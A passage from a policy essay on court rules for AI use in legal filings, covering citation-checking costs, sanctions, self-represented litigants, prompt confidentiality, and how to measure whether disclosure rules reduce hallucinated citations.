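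Disclosure is also difficult because lawyers' ordinary software increasingly contains AI. The Civil Justice Council expects that it will soon be hard to tell when a lawyer has used AI. It fears that declarations would lead to more questions and delay, and that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility onto it. Its working group disagreed about whether research software should count. The Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida listed Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel as generative AI but exempted routine research on such platforms, so a lawyer's duty to disclose could depend on which feature of the same product they used. These objections seem decisive against a bare statement that "AI assisted with this document", which will soon be true of almost every document, but they don't apply to a rule about whether the citations are correct.

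Most of the time needed to show sources goes to checking them, which drafters should already do. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases and a lawyer who charges $300 an hour needs ten minutes to read the relevant part of each. The lawyer already owes the court that reading, which takes five hours and costs $1,500. Copying the passages into a record might take two more minutes per case, adding an hour and $300. At the same rates, the MAHA report, with over 500 references, would need about 83 hours of reading and 17 of recording, or two and a half weeks' work for one person. That is modest for a commission with 14 members. A body with less money could keep records only for the claims behind its main recommendations.

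On the same figures, promises alone may not be enough. A lawyer who skips the reading saves $1,500. American courts have ordered a payment in only about a quarter of the decisions that involve lawyers, the median payment is $3,000, and those decisions cover only errors that someone noticed.

People without lawyers have the most to lose. They account for most of the American cases and may have only a chatbot to help them. In Florida they make the same promise as a lawyer and could have a valid claim dismissed because they trusted a false citation. The Civil Justice Council was reluctant to discourage them from using AI and noted that they might ignore a duty to declare it. Its final report called for urgent work on guidance for them, according to Local Government Lawyer. But their opponents have to spend money answering invented cases, and exempting people without lawyers would defeat much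 of the rule's purpose because they are the larger group of offenders. The fairest solution may be for courts to look up citations automatically when someone files a document and ask the filer about any case the software can't find. The software shouldn't reject filings itself, given today's false alarm rates.

Prompts and drafts can contain a client's secrets or a lawyer's strategy. The Federal Court of Australia warns that entering restricted information into an AI tool can breach a lawyer's obligations, and that even a closed tool can cause a breach if someone later uses its output for a different purpose. This is a good reason to keep prompts on file and show them to a judge only in a dispute. A claim-level record avoids most of the problem because it need contain only the published text, the sources and the checker's name. Software can look up references from the reference list alone,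 but to compare claims with sources it also needs sentences from the draft, which ESTA's ban would forbid sharing for a draft standard.

### Whether any rule has reduced errors

The Supreme Court of Florida's opinion, the Civil Justice Council's consultation paper and the Federal Court of Australia's practice note cite no measurement of whether such rules reduce false citations. When the Australian court reviews its practice note, it plans to use the disclosures it has received. Those disclosures will show how people use AI to prepare evidence, but not how many citations are wrong.

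Florida's new rule could provide a test, but comparing case counts before and after it won't settle much. Rabb (2026), in *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*, found 54 Florida cases in Charlotin's database shortly before the rule took effect. The number could fall because models have improved, or rise because judges, who now have an explicit power to impose sanctions, write more decisions.

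It would be better to look up every citation in random samples of filings from before and after 15 June, and to do the same in a state that didn't change its rules. In early 2026, before the court abolished the patchwork of circuit rules, some Florida circuits required disclosure and certification. Researchers could also compare filings from those circuits in that period with filings from any circuits that didn't require them.
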